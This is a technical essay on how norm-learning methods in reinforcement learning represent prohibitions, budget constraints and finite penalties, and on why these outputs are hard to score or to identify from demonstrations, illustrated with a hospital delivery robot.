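# Absolute prohibitions and graded penalties in the scoring of learned norms

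## What do norm-learning methods produce, and why is a common score hard to define?

Norm learning is the task of working out, from how people or other agents behave, which actions a community permits and which it does not. A norm may be a law, a safety procedure or a local custom. Norm learning is studied mostly in machine learning and robotics, where designers want machines to learn unwritten expectations. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which software agents must discover the hidden norm of a simulated community. The paper begins with a new employee at a care home, who has to find out where to walk without disturbing the residents, when anyone may change the television channel, and how people line up for snacks. A care robot working there would have to learn the same things.

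Some programs that learn norms return a rule that the agent may never break. Others return a finite penalty that reduces the agent's task reward each time it breaks the norm, so a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty. Comparing how well these programs learned a norm requires a score that applies to both kinds of output. Such a score is hard to define, and the difficulty starts in the mathematics that the programs share.

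### Demonstrations and decision processes

Most of this work models behaviour as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in some state, picks an action, moves to a new state with a certain probability and receives a reward. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total discounted reward. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run through the process. It serves as a demonstration when the learner assumes that the person who produced it respects the norm, at least mostly.

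An MDP usually allows actions that the norm forbids. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a general model of driving with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a particular road the legal limit may be 100 km/h, and a particular engine may manage only 4 m/s². Their method treats both limits as constraints that the general model leaves out. Li and colleagues distinguish legal from physical limits. In their simulated community, a forbidden move remains physically possible, and the agent that makes it receives a public sanction.

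The older way to learn from demonstrations is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function under which the observed behaviour would be optimal. As Scobee and Sastry note, many reward functions usually fit. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes every policy optimal. Constraint learning narrows the search by assuming that the task reward is known and attributing the unexplained part of the behaviour to a constraint. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, defend this assumption on the ground that designers can usually write down the task but find it hard to list what to avoid along the way. In their cartoon example, an expert takes the longer of two bridges because a lion occupies the shorter one. A learner that knows the reward for speed but doesn't know about the lion can still infer that something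 is wrong with the short bridge. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, also take the reward as given, but for the more cautious reason that behaviour alone makes it difficult to tell whether an expert is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward, or doing both.

### Four outputs for one norm

A robot that will deliver supplies in a hospital might learn from the staff's rounds. The staff never cut through the isolation ward, even when that is the shortest route. Existing methods could express this norm in four ways.

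The learner might return a logical rule. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, infer formulas of linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. The symbol G means "now and at every later step", so the ward norm becomes G ¬ward, which says that the robot is not in the ward at any step. Their program searches for short formulas that fit the demonstrations better than they fit random behaviour. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, likewise learn specifications that are either true or false of a whole trajectory, partly because such specifications combine in well-defined ways, unlike ad hoc sums of rewards. Another motive, given in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021), is that moving a goal or slightly altering the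 transition probabilities can change the task that a fixed reward encodes.

Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, use a different method to infer explicit prohibitions. Their program identifies the goal behind an observed plan, generates the other plans that would have reached the same goal, and marks as possibly forbidden anything that appears only in the plans nobody carried out. For example, if a traveller from Aberdeen to Paris could change in London but never does, that is evidence that London is forbidden.

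Kasenberg and Scheutz point out that a formula that is only true or false cannot distinguish an agent that almost always complies from one that never does. They therefore add a "violation cost", the smallest discounted number of time steps that must be deleted from a trajectory to make the formula true. A robot that strays into the ward for two steps has a lower violation cost than one that parks there. But they do not define how to convert violation cost into task reward (their version of the MDP has no reward), so it measures how far a trajectory departs from the rule but not what gain would justify the departure.

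A hard constraint removes the violating actions from the robot's choices. Scobee and Sastry represent it as a set C of state-action pairs. If A(s) is the set of actions available in state s, the constrained agent chooses from

A(s) \ {a : (s, a) ∈ C},

that is, from whatever remains after the forbidden actions are gone. For the hospital, C contains every move that leads into the ward. To find C, Scobee and Sastry assume that the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its reward, and drops to zero if the trajectory contains a forbidden pair. They then pick the constraints that rule out the most probable trajectories among those that nobody demonstrated, while ruling out none of the demonstrations. One recorded nurse in the ward would be enough to block the inference.

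The third possibility is a budget constraint, which comes from the theory of constrained MDPs. Let c(s, a) be a cost, here 1 for each move into the ward and 0 for everything else. The robot maximises its expected discounted reward subject to

E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ε,

where E is the average over the trajectories that its policy produces and ε is the budget. With ε = 0 this is the hard constraint again. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, mention the condition that makes it so: costs must never be negative. An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if the numbers themselves are zero, so no trajectory with positive probability may enter the ward. With ε above zero some entries become acceptable. Leaving discounting aside, a budget of 0.02 per delivery lets the robot enter the ward on two deliveries in a hundred. Gaurav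 and colleagues illustrate the difference with a limit of three units of energy, which may apply to every single run or only to the average run. They favour the average because in an uncertain environment an agent can rarely bring the probability of a violation down to zero.

Finally, the learner may return a reward function with a penalty in it:

r(s, a) − λ c(s, a), with λ > 0.

The robot now maximises a single quantity, and λ is the penalty for one entry. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, learn such penalties by estimating what to subtract from the known task reward to make the demonstrations likely. In their test grids, a straight move loses 4 points, each violation loses 50, and reaching the goal earns 10. Their motivating case is a driver who breaks the speed limit in an emergency, which a hard constraint could not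 represent.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the budget problem can be rewritten as a penalty problem, maximising r − λc, if λ has the right value. That value depends on the task's rewards, transition probabilities and ε, so the same budget would imply a different penalty per entry in a compact hospital than in a sprawling one.

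Hard constraints can also become budgets when they are implemented in software. Anwar and colleagues aim to learn hard constraints, but their neural network gives each action a degree of feasibility strictly between 0 and 1, so every action has some cost. No policy would satisfy a budget ε of exactly zero, so they train with a very small positive one. Subramanian and colleagues describe this workaround as usual practice. A method that its designers class as "hard" may therefore tolerate a little violation for purely numerical reasons.

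### Two meanings of "soft constraint"

The literature uses "soft constraint" for both the budget and the penalty, which makes results easy to misread. Gaurav, Liu, Anwar, Subramanian and their respective colleagues call a constraint soft when the agent has to satisfy it only on average, while Glazier and colleagues call it soft when each violation incurs a penalty. Glazier and colleagues start from the same constrained MDP as the others and agree that a zero budget makes a constraint hard, but they soften constraints by using penalties instead of raising the budget. Gaurav and colleagues point out that earlier probabilistic constraints, including those of Glazier's group, are not the soft constraints of constrained MDPs.

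The term "soft constraint" still has no settled meaning. *DRIVE* (2025), a method for autonomous driving, uses it for a graded cost on each transition, learned from expert drivers. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) uses "soft" for both penalties added to the reward and Lagrangian methods, a standard technique for budget constraints. Oren and Meneguzzi call norms in general soft constraints, although their own program returns prohibitions and obligations.

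The two meanings lead to different conduct. Under a budget of two entries per hundred deliveries, the robot will save its entries for the two most valuable shortcuts, lose no reward for them, and refuse a third however much it would gain. Under a penalty, it loses reward for every entry but will enter any number of times if each entry gains more than the penalty subtracts. The plainer names avoid the confusion. A budget constraint limits expected total cost, a penalty subtracts a finite amount of reward for each violation, and a prohibition is a norm that no gain in the task can outweigh.

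### Three learners with the same record

Suppose that in every recorded delivery, the shortcut through the ward would have gained the staff at most 10 points more task reward than the best permitted course. This difference is what is at stake in the delivery. Three learners study the record: learner A returns "never enter", learner B returns a penalty of 1,000 points per entry, and learner C returns a penalty of 15 points per entry.

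A robot that optimises exactly would go round the ward under any of the three outputs if a shortcut were worth 10 points and counted as one entry. Entering would leave it 990 points worse off under B's penalty and 5 points worse off under C's, while A's rule gives it no option but to go round. Under all three outputs, the robot matches every demonstration. Liu and colleagues describe a simpler version of the same situation, in which a route through a certain state earns 10, a detour earns 9, and the expert always takes the detour. A ban on the state explains this, and so does any penalty slightly above 1. The outputs still differ, because C's robot will enter the ward if a shortcut is worth more than 15 points. Whether richer demonstrations could distinguish a ban from a penalty is a separate question about evidence.

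Suppose the hospital's true norm is an absolute prohibition and an evaluator wants to score the three answers. A natural common measure is the break-even stake, the gain at which an agent that follows the learned norm is indifferent between complying and violating. It is 15 for C, 1,000 for B and infinite for A. Subtraction cannot rank B and C, because both are infinitely far from the truth. Replacing infinity with a finite number helps little. If the evaluator uses 100 for the prohibition, C is off by 85 and B by 900, so C scores better even though its penalty is weaker. If she uses 1,000, B gets the same score as A.

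She could instead map the whole range to scores between 0 and 1, for instance by giving a penalty λ the score λ / (λ + k) and a prohibition the score 1. The constant k is the penalty whose score is 0.5.

| Learner | Output | Break-even stake | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 100 | Score, k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | never enter | infinite | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | penalty of 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
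| C | penalty of 15 | 15 | 0.938 | 0.130 | 0.001 |

The order is now sensible, but the gaps between the scores depend on k. Depending on its value, B can score as nearly perfect or nearly worthless, and C can score just below B or far below it. Choosing k in effect means judging how much a shortcut through the ward might one day be worth, and the demonstrations provide no evidence about values above 10 points.

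A penalty's size also has meaning only relative to the task reward. If the hospital multiplies all its rewards and penalties by ten, every robot behaves as before, yet C's penalty is now 150 while A's "never" has not changed. Glazier and colleagues estimate penalties in the units of the known reward, which is enough within one environment. To compare environments with different scales, they convert penalties into probabilities that a constraint exists. The scale of cost functions in budget constraints is even less fixed. Gaurav and colleagues note that multiplying the cost and the threshold by the same number yields an equivalent constraint, so the size of a learned cost is uninformative without its threshold.

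Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study how selection shapes the way an agent resolves conflicts between its task and a rule of conduct. They observe that a large enough task reward can outweigh a rule that carries a finite penalty, and they treat a prohibition as the limiting case of an ever stronger prior belief. Their continuum measures the strength of the prior rather than the size of the penalty, but the idea also applies to penalties, where 1,000 is further toward "never" than 15. This ordering leaves open how much more credit B deserves for its larger penalty.

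Researchers who have compared the two kinds of learner directly have had to adjust their measures. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) compares a penalty learner with Scobee and Sastry's hard-constraint method on false positives, meaning constraints that the learner reports where none exists. That count requires a yes-or-no answer for each possible constraint, so the paper had to adapt its definitions of false positive and false negative for the tests on graded penalties.

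An evaluator can also score the behaviour of the resulting agents instead of the methods' outputs. Li and colleagues do this, and their benchmark combines absolute and graded treatments of norms. They define a norm as a classification of behaviour into permissible and impermissible. The newcomer's reward, however, is its task reward minus a finite λ for each sanction, so in principle a large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty for a violation. Their main measure counts a test episode as a success only if the newcomer completes its task without any violations, which the best language model in their study did in 55.3% of episodes. Scoring behaviour removes the need to compare a formula with a number, but it makes the result depend on how much an agent can gain by violating a norm in the test episodes. In a hospital where no shortcut ever saves more than 10 points, A, B and C would all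 receive full marks.

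## Can behaviour show whether a norm is absolute or only costly to break?

The three learners in the hospital could all match the record because refusing a gain sets only a lower bound on the penalty. If an exact optimiser goes round the ward when entering would gain it 10 points, an observer learns that either its penalty λ is above 10 (leaving exact ties aside) or it follows a prohibition. Watching it refuse the same gain again adds nothing, because it makes the same choice every time. Refusing a larger gain raises the lower bound, but only a violation could set an upper bound. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) state the general point in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*: if an expert gives up 1 point of reward to avoid an unsafe state, subtracting 1 + β from the reward there reproduces the choice for any positive β.

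Avoiding an act is also evidence of a norm only if the agent would otherwise have had reason to do it. In Scobee and Sastry's simulated grid, the true rules banned a diagonal move up and to the left, but their method did not find the ban because an agent heading for the goal would hardly ever make that move anyway. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in two of their four grid worlds, where the match between learned and true constraints levelled off below 100% because some forbidden cells had no effect on the expert's best route.

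### Evidence from agents that make mistakes

People are not exact optimisers, and their mistakes carry information. When the agent chooses between one shortcut and one detour, with gain g and penalty λ, Scobee and Sastry's exponential model of noisy choice gives

P(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(λ − g)).

The probability of violating an absolute prohibition is zero, however much the agent would gain. With only a penalty, we would expect an occasional violation, so each refusal is slight evidence for a prohibition.

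For learner C, with a penalty of 15 and a gain of 10, the probability of a violation is 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.67%, so one refusal favours the prohibition by a factor of only 1.0067. An observer needs 447 refusals to reach odds of 20 to 1, since ln 20 / ln(1 + e⁻⁵) ≈ 446.1. For learner B, with a penalty of 1,000, the observer needs about 2.7 × 10⁴³⁰ refusals, more than any hospital could record.

The number needed falls quickly as the stakes approach the penalty:

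| Gain refused | Chance of violation under a penalty of 15 | Refusals needed for 20 to 1 in favour of a prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0045% | about 66,000 |
| 10 | 0.67% | 447 |
| 14 | 27% | 10 |
| 15 | 50% | 5 |
| 20 | 99.3% | 1 |

An observer therefore learns far more from higher stakes than from repetition. After N refusals of a gain g, the observer can reject penalties up to roughly g + ln(N/3) at odds of 20 to 1. With a million refusals of a 10-point gain, the observer can reject penalties only up to about 22.7 points.

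Rejecting a penalty of 15 is also much easier than rejecting penalties in general. Suppose the observer compares a prohibition with the whole range of possible penalties, and puts half her weight on that range above 30. A clean record is almost as likely under those larger penalties as under the prohibition, so even a million refusals at 10 points leave her with odds of at most about 2 to 1 in favour of the prohibition.

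These figures assume that the refusals are independent and that the record is complete. If one nurse always follows the route she learned in her first week, her 447 deliveries are closer to a single decision. An incomplete record is a worse problem. In their treatment of random environments, Scobee and Sastry assume that demonstrations comply with the constraints because somebody chose them as demonstrations. If, before handing over the record, the hospital deletes every delivery that went through the ward, the record will contain no such deliveries whatever the norm is, and the refusals will no longer favour a prohibition over a penalty.

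### What the identifiability theorems establish

A reward or constraint is identifiable if perfect knowledge of the expert's policy would determine it. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies the case in which the observer knows the constraints and has to infer the reward. Its result also applies to learned penalties, since a penalty is part of a reward function.

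One of their examples has a single state and two actions, with rewards of 0 and 2. If the expert's objective includes a bonus for randomness (the entropy of its choices), it picks the worse action about 12% of the time. The noisy-choice formula gives this probability as 1/(1 + e²), so an observer who knows it exactly can calculate the reward difference of 2. With another standard regulariser, based on the squared size of the choice probabilities, the expert never picks the worse action. Any reward difference of 1 or more would produce the same behaviour, so the observer can't put a lower limit on the unused action's reward.

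Their general theorem describes every reward that explains a given expert, assuming, roughly, that some policy satisfies all the constraints with room to spare. Starting from one reward that fits, the observer can lower the reward of any action the expert never takes and raise the reward of whatever a binding constraint limits. She can also apply potential shaping, which assigns a value to each state and adjusts the rewards for moving between states so that the adjustments add up to the same total on every route. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to much more general state and action spaces, for a fixed starting distribution and fixed transition probabilities. Behaviour still identifies rewards only up to potential shaping and changes to events that the optimal policy never produces, so it does not determine the exact penalty for breaking a norm that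 the expert never breaks.

Under entropy-based noise, an observer who knew the policy exactly could tell a finite penalty from a prohibition, because any finite penalty leaves violation some positive probability and a prohibition makes it zero. In practice she has only a sample, and 447 and 2.7 × 10⁴³⁰ are the sample sizes needed to detect that difference. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a guarantee for finite samples, but it concerns how well the learned reward reproduces the expert's performance and policy in the same environment. It doesn't bound the error in the reward of an action that the expert almost never takes. It also assumes a bounded class of rewards, which rules out an infinite penalty.

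Budgets and penalties can be indistinguishable even with perfect knowledge of the expert's behaviour. In a variant of the two-action example, a budget allows the better action at most 75% of the time, and the expert uses it exactly that often. An expert with no budget but a penalty of about 0.9 on the better action would behave identically. The two experts could behave differently if the budget or the environment changed. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a learned reward carries over to all nearby transition probabilities and all constraint thresholds only if the observer has determined it up to an added constant. This theorem also assumes that the expert is optimal for some reward in the class considered, and that the regulariser keeps every action in use, as entropy does. If the form of the reward is unrestricted, demonstrations from a single environment cannot determine it that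 precisely.

The 2024 paper by Yue and colleagues covers the opposite case, in which the reward is known and the cost is unknown. It describes all the cost functions that make the expert's policy optimal when the budget is zero, or when the budget is positive and the expert never randomises. If an action would earn more reward than the expert's choice but the expert never takes it, it must have a higher expected cost. With a zero budget, this means only that its cost is positive. The cost can be any positive amount up to a cap fixed in advance for the analysis. Its size doesn't affect behaviour, because a cost of 0.001 rules out the action as firmly as a cost of 1,000.

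The behaviour therefore shows which actions carry a penalty, and the method treats them as prohibited because it assumes a zero budget. It would have returned the same ban if the hospital staff had been weighing a 15-point penalty. The choice of which actions to ban is also partly a convention. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) points out that different sets of constraints may explain the same demonstrations, and methods in this family look for the smallest set that makes the demonstrations most likely.

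### What sets the size of a learned penalty

When the demonstrations contain no violations, raising the penalty always improves the fit, so the best-fitting penalty is infinite. If a program returns a finite penalty, something other than the demonstrations has determined its size.

A prior can keep the estimated penalty finite even when every observation is a refusal. Suppose a learner starts with an exponential prior, which treats larger penalties as steadily less likely, and returns the most probable penalty after 447 refusals of a 10-point gain. The estimate is 18.4 if the prior has a mean of 10, and 20.7 if the mean is 100. A hundred times as many refusals would raise the first estimate only to 23.0. A regularisation term proportional to the size of the penalty has the same effect as this prior.

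The assumed noise level matters even when violations occur. The usual model has a parameter β for how closely the agent follows its rewards, which multiplies λ − g in the formula above. Scobee and Sastry absorb it into the reward. Suppose staff enter the ward on 0.67% of the occasions when 10 points are at stake. From this record, a learner infers a penalty of 15 if it assumes β = 1, 20 if it assumes β = 0.5, and 60 if it assumes β = 0.1. When an evaluator compares the penalties inferred by two programs, any difference may therefore come from the programs' assumptions about human error.

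In neural methods, the form of the output plays a similar role. Subramanian and colleagues describe a common set-up in which the network gives each trajectory a feasibility φ, and the trajectory's likelihood is proportional to e^(βr)·φ. Multiplying by φ is the same as subtracting −ln(φ)/β from the reward. At β = 1, a feasibility of 0.001 is a penalty of 6.9 points. Since the output never reaches zero, a network meant to learn a hard constraint fits the data with a finite penalty, whose size depends on how close to zero training pushes the output.

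The same problem arises in deciding how many rules to learn. Scobee and Sastry note that if their method could ban any set of state-action pairs, it would always ban every pair absent from the demonstrations. They discuss penalising larger sets, but instead add one constraint at a time and stop when the next would improve the fit by less than a threshold. In their simulated grid, lower thresholds produced more false constraints. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the learned rules matched the recorded behaviour closely but banned many things that the true rules allowed. In a test with 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor, the method found the obstacle but missed some of its cells and added three false constraints elsewhere.

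### What one violation does to each learner

Suppose a nurse walks through the ward in one of the 447 deliveries. Under a ban, her trajectory has a probability of zero. Scobee and Sastry multiply the probabilities of all the trajectories together, so the whole record also has a probability of zero, regardless of the other 446 deliveries. The program has to drop the ban or, as they note, may use a less restrictive set of constraints, such as one that allows people through the doorway she used.

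Later rule learners are just as strict. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) infers shared constraints from experts with different preferences. It takes candidate constraints only from states that no expert visited, so a single visit rules a state out. *ILCL* (2025), a method for learning temporal-logic rules, requires the experts' expected violation of the learned rule to be exactly zero.

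After one entry into the ward, a penalty learner lowers its estimate of the penalty from 18.4 to 16.0 with the prior whose mean is 10, and from 20.7 to 16.1 with the prior whose mean is 100. This violation is more informative about the size of the penalty than hundreds of refusals because it sets an upper bound, which refusals could not do. The two estimates, which differed more before the violation, therefore nearly coincide.

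The nurse may have broken the norm by taking a wrong turning, so the record doesn't show that the norm carries only a finite penalty. An absolute ban combined with a slip rate of 1 in 447 explains the record as well as a penalty of about 16 does. Deliveries with different gains from breaking the norm could separate the two explanations. If slips are unrelated to gain, they should stay near 0.2%, whereas a penalty of 16.1 predicts violations in 1.6% of deliveries at a gain of 12 and 11% at a gain of 14. Scobee and Sastry suggest extending their method to constraints that demonstrators occasionally break, which would help when nobody has labelled the runs as successes or failures.

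She may also have been answering an alarm, in which case the rule might be "never enter except in an emergency". Whether an exception applies depends on the kind of reason she had, while whether a penalty is outweighed depends on how much is at stake. Emergencies tend to involve both an unusual reason and unusually high stakes, so records of them will often fit either a prohibition with an exception or a graded penalty.

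### Learning constraints without unsafe data

For many safety norms, waiting for violations is unacceptable. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) try to learn constraints without observing violations. Their method, CF-KKT, first learns from compliant demonstrations how the environment responds to actions. Starting from a state the expert visited, it then randomly alters the expert's actions and predicts the results. If the altered actions would have earned more reward than the expert's, including reward that could follow later, the method treats them as a probable violation and trains a neural network accordingly.

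A short proof supports this step. If the expert's trajectory earns the most reward of all permitted trajectories, any trajectory that earns more must break the constraint somewhere. The proof assumes a hard constraint, a known reward, and exact knowledge of the environment and of future rewards. Zhang and colleagues do not expect these conditions to hold exactly and use the test as an approximation.

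CF-KKT locates constraints fairly well. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions (their intersection divided by their union) averaged 0.707. An earlier method, ICSDICE, averaged 0.425, although it also received data from policies that might break the rules. On five simulated robot tasks, CF-KKT reduced violations by 34.6% to 96.8% compared with ICSDICE. In one task, where part of a four-legged robot's space was blocked off, the average fell from 82.3 to 15.3 violating steps per 1,000.

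CF-KKT cannot establish that a constraint is absolute, because its proof assumes that it is. An exact optimiser with a 15-point penalty would turn down the same 10-point improvements, and CF-KKT would still mark them as violations. In the underlying theory, the exact conditions for a constrained optimum give each constraint a multiplier that resembles a penalty. However, the multiplier measures how much reward the agent would gain if the limit moved slightly, not how much reward it would take to make the expert break the norm. CF-KKT also caps its multipliers at a fixed maximum to keep training stable.

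Researchers can also choose which demonstrations to collect. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents an algorithm that generates new demonstrations based on how much they should help in learning the constraint. The hospital could likewise vary the stakes by setting up deliveries in which the shortcut is worth 20 or 200 points. As the table above suggests, a few such trials would reveal more than years of routine records, though each refusal would still only raise the lower bound on the penalty.

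### Sanctions and direct questions

A sanction can reveal a norm even where compliance is uninformative, because it shows how the community responds to a violation. NormGym gives its newcomers this kind of evidence. The size of the sanction is a poor guide to whether the norm is absolute. A hospital that suspends a nurse for a week after she enters the ward has imposed a finite loss, but that doesn't mean it allows entry to anyone willing to accept a week's suspension. The response to profitable or repeated violations would be more informative. If the hospital did allow entry on those terms, it would have no reason to object when someone entered again and accepted another suspension. If it regarded the norm as absolute, it would be more likely to increase the sanction until entering was no longer worthwhile, or to dismiss the offender. Scobee and Sastry's method and CF-KKT learn from demonstrations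 alone, so neither could use this evidence.

People can be asked about stakes that have never arisen. A nurse who says that no saving of time could justify a shortcut through the ward is making a claim about every possible gain, and no finite set of deliveries can cover them all. Subramanian and colleagues come close to this kind of evidence by interpreting the feasibility of a trajectory, such as a driver's lane change, as the share of people who would judge it safe. They represent uncertainty about that share with a probability distribution, so a user can ask for a value that the true share exceeds with, say, 90% confidence. Too few demonstrations produce a very restrictive constraint, so the user can tell that more are needed. But the method estimates people's judgements from expert trajectories rather than by asking them.

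Even a real survey may not show whether a norm is absolute. If 70% of people call a lane change safe, the other 30% may disagree about the risk, and the figure doesn't measure what gain would justify taking it. To test for a prohibition, researchers would have to ask the same people about the same violation at increasing gains and see whether their answers changed. They would also have to allow for the difference between what people say and what they do. The nurse may sincerely answer "never" and still run through the ward when a patient on the other side stops breathing. An evaluator must therefore decide whether the learner was supposed to recover the norm she endorses, inferred from her answer, or the norm she follows, inferred from her conduct.

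## How large must a penalty be before it acts as a prohibition?

If the evaluator chooses the norm that the nurse endorses, the correct answer is an absolute prohibition. Learner B's penalty of 1,000 points per entry is then an incorrect description of the norm, but it still produces the right conduct as long as no shortcut is worth that much. A penalty is sufficient for a task if every optimal policy under it avoids violation. The definition requires this of every optimal policy because an agent may choose either course when violating and complying score the same.

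When a single choice leads straight to a violation, any penalty larger than the gain is enough. The calculation is harder when the violation comes long after the decision that caused it, or when it happens only some of the time.

### Penalties for delayed violations

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for tasks without randomness, some finite penalty is large enough to act as a prohibition. A state is viable if some course of action from it avoids failure forever. A robot that has driven off the edge of a shelf is no longer in a viable state, even before it hits the floor. The designer subtracts a penalty p when the agent reaches a failure state, and the run ends there. The proof assumes that once the agent leaves the viable states, it fails within some fixed number of steps T, whatever it does.

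Under that assumption there is a finite threshold p*. For any penalty above p*, every optimal controller that starts in a viable state avoids failure, and it earns as much task reward as any failure-avoiding controller could. Raising the penalty further changes nothing, because an agent that never fails never pays it. In discrete time the threshold is

p* = [ R_U · (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in) / γ − V_min ] / γ^T.

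The formula comes from comparing the best case for leaving the viable states with the worst case for staying. R_out is the highest reward for any step that ends outside the viable states, and R_in is the lowest reward for any step that ends inside them. Once outside, the agent can collect at most R_U per step for T + 1 steps, and the fraction after R_U adds up those steps with discounting. V_min is the lowest value that the best failure-avoiding course has in any viable state. Leaving is therefore worth at most

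R_out + γ [ R_U · (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) − p γ^T ],

while staying is worth at least R_in + γ V_min. Requiring the first to be smaller than the second and solving for p gives p*.

The threshold is divided by γ^T, so it grows exponentially with the delay. With γ = 0.5, each extra step of delay halves the weight an agent gives the penalty, so the penalty needed roughly doubles. The table shows p* for a task in which rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the worst viable state offers no reward (R_U = R_out = 1, R_in = V_min = 0).

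| Longest delay before failure (T) | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 5 steps | 127 | 9.8 | 7.2 |
| 10 steps | 4,095 | 22.9 | 12.7 |
| 20 steps | 4,194,303 | 82.4 | 24.5 |

A short-sighted agent may need a penalty millions of times larger than any single reward. Greater patience usually lowers this threshold, but Massiani and colleagues point out an exception. If complying brings negative rewards, a more patient agent counts more of them, which lowers V_min and raises the threshold.

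Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a simpler bound. In their model the agent stays in the unsafe state forever and loses C at every step. If an unsafe action always leads to a violation within H steps, every optimal policy is safe when

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest task rewards per step. Their experiments used γ = 0.99 and looked 10 steps ahead. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 1/0.904 − 1, or about 0.106 per step. This looks tiny beside the 12.7 in the table, but a loss of 0.106 at every future step adds up to 10.6 at the moment of failure. The remaining difference comes from how the two papers count steps. An evaluator who compares learned penalties must therefore check whether the agent pays once or repeatedly.

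The bound also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. If the designer subtracts 1 from every task reward, so that rewards run from −1 to 0, the bound rises from 0.106 to 1.106. The ranking of courses that never fail stays the same, but the penalty must be larger because failing now lets the agent avoid negative task rewards.

Both bounds are sufficient but may be higher than necessary, because they compare the best conceivable reward for failing with the worst conceivable reward for complying, and there may be no state that offers both. Massiani and colleagues describe one case in which their bound is exact. A robot loses 1 point per unit of time while it drives along a shelf, gains 1 per unit while falling, and breaks when it lands. With a shelf of length 1, a speed of 0.2 and a discounting time constant of 1, their formula gives a threshold of 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of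 time and 295 if it takes five.

For a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, the penalty needed to act as a prohibition depends mostly on how the designer writes the reward. If the satellite earns 1 point at its target state and nothing elsewhere, any positive penalty is enough. If it earns the point for being near the right altitude at any speed, the penalty must be at least about 111. A third version, which subtracts reward for high speed and thruster use, requires about 136. The dynamics, failure states and target are the same in all three. A learned penalty of 120 would therefore act as a prohibition under the first two rewards but not under the third.

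### Why no fixed penalty is sufficient for every task

Suppose m is the threshold a penalty must exceed to be sufficient for some task. Multiplying all rewards and penalties by the same positive number k leaves behaviour unchanged, so the same task with rewards k times as large has a threshold of km. Massiani's formula scales in the same way because every term in its brackets is a reward or a sum of rewards. Thomas's formula also scales this way.

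If the most a violation can gain, m, is above zero, a fixed penalty λ stops being sufficient once the task rewards are multiplied by a factor k greater than λ/m. In the recorded deliveries, the shortcut gains at most 10 points, so m = 10. C's penalty of 15 therefore fails when the task rewards grow by more than half, and B's fails when they grow more than a hundredfold. A's prohibition holds for every k.

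This argument applies when the task rewards really grow but the learned penalty stays fixed. If multiplying by k only changed the units, the penalty would be multiplied by k too, and the argument would prove nothing. For example, a robot that learned its penalty while delivering linen might later carry blood for an operation, with a task reward 200 times as large. The program that Thomas and colleagues built avoids the problem by recalculating C from the highest and lowest rewards observed so far, but a learned penalty supplied as a fixed number isn't adjusted this way.

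Anyone who says a penalty "acts as a prohibition" therefore has to specify for which tasks. For the recorded deliveries, B's penalty is 100 times the threshold and C's is 1.5 times. An evaluator could report the ratio of penalty to threshold, but she would still have to decide which deliveries the robot may face. Only tests at higher stakes would show whether trained agents fail where the ratio predicts.

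### When an act only risks a violation

The hospital might have a narrow corridor beside the ward. Taking it gains the robot 10 points, but now and then a swinging door knocks the robot into the ward. If this happens with probability q, the expected loss is qλ, so the robot avoids the corridor only if

λ > g / q,

where g is the gain. At q = 1% the penalty must exceed 1,000, which puts B exactly at break-even. At q = 0.1% it must exceed 10,000. If the long way round carries some risk q₀ of its own, only the difference counts, and the condition becomes λ > g / (q − q₀).

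An absolute prohibition stops the robot from delivering anything if the long way round also carries a risk, even of 0.001%, because a zero risk budget then rules out every route. Treating the prohibition as an infinite penalty doesn't help, because both routes then have an expected value of minus infinity and the safer one doesn't score higher.

Gaurav and colleagues argue for budget constraints because of this difficulty. They accept hard constraints for deterministic environments but call them inadequate for stochastic ones. A limit on the average can also allow for noisy sensors and occasional violations by the experts.

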